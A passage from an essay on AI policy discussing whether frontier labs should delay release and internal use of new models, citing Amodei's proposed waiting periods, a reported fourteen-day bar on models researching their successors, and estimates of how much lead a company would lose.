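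His argument is strongest for models that do much of a company's research, and weaker for a model whose main danger is that strangers could use it to break into computers. His advice also conflicts with the company's interests, because the company loses if its lead shrinks, while he considers a wider spread of advanced AI partly a benefit. So companies are unlikely to follow it unless competition or the law pushes them to.

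Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November and delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from doing research on its successors for fourteen days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These measures partly meet the objection in the AI Futures essay because they delay internal use as well as release. But fourteen days is short, and if staff keep using a new model after that while its release is on hold, the gap between insiders and the public will still widen.

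Such a wait may reduce the company's lead only slightly. Suppose a new model would raise the speed of research from 1.7 to 1.9 times normal. The company would then lose 0.2 months of progress for each month it waited, or about three days for a fourteen-day wait and eighteen days for a ninety-day wait. It would lose more if each model were a bigger improvement on the last, but that is also when there is most reason to study the model first. A law would impose the same wait on every American laboratory, so none of them would lose ground to another, though a foreign rival could still gain on them all.
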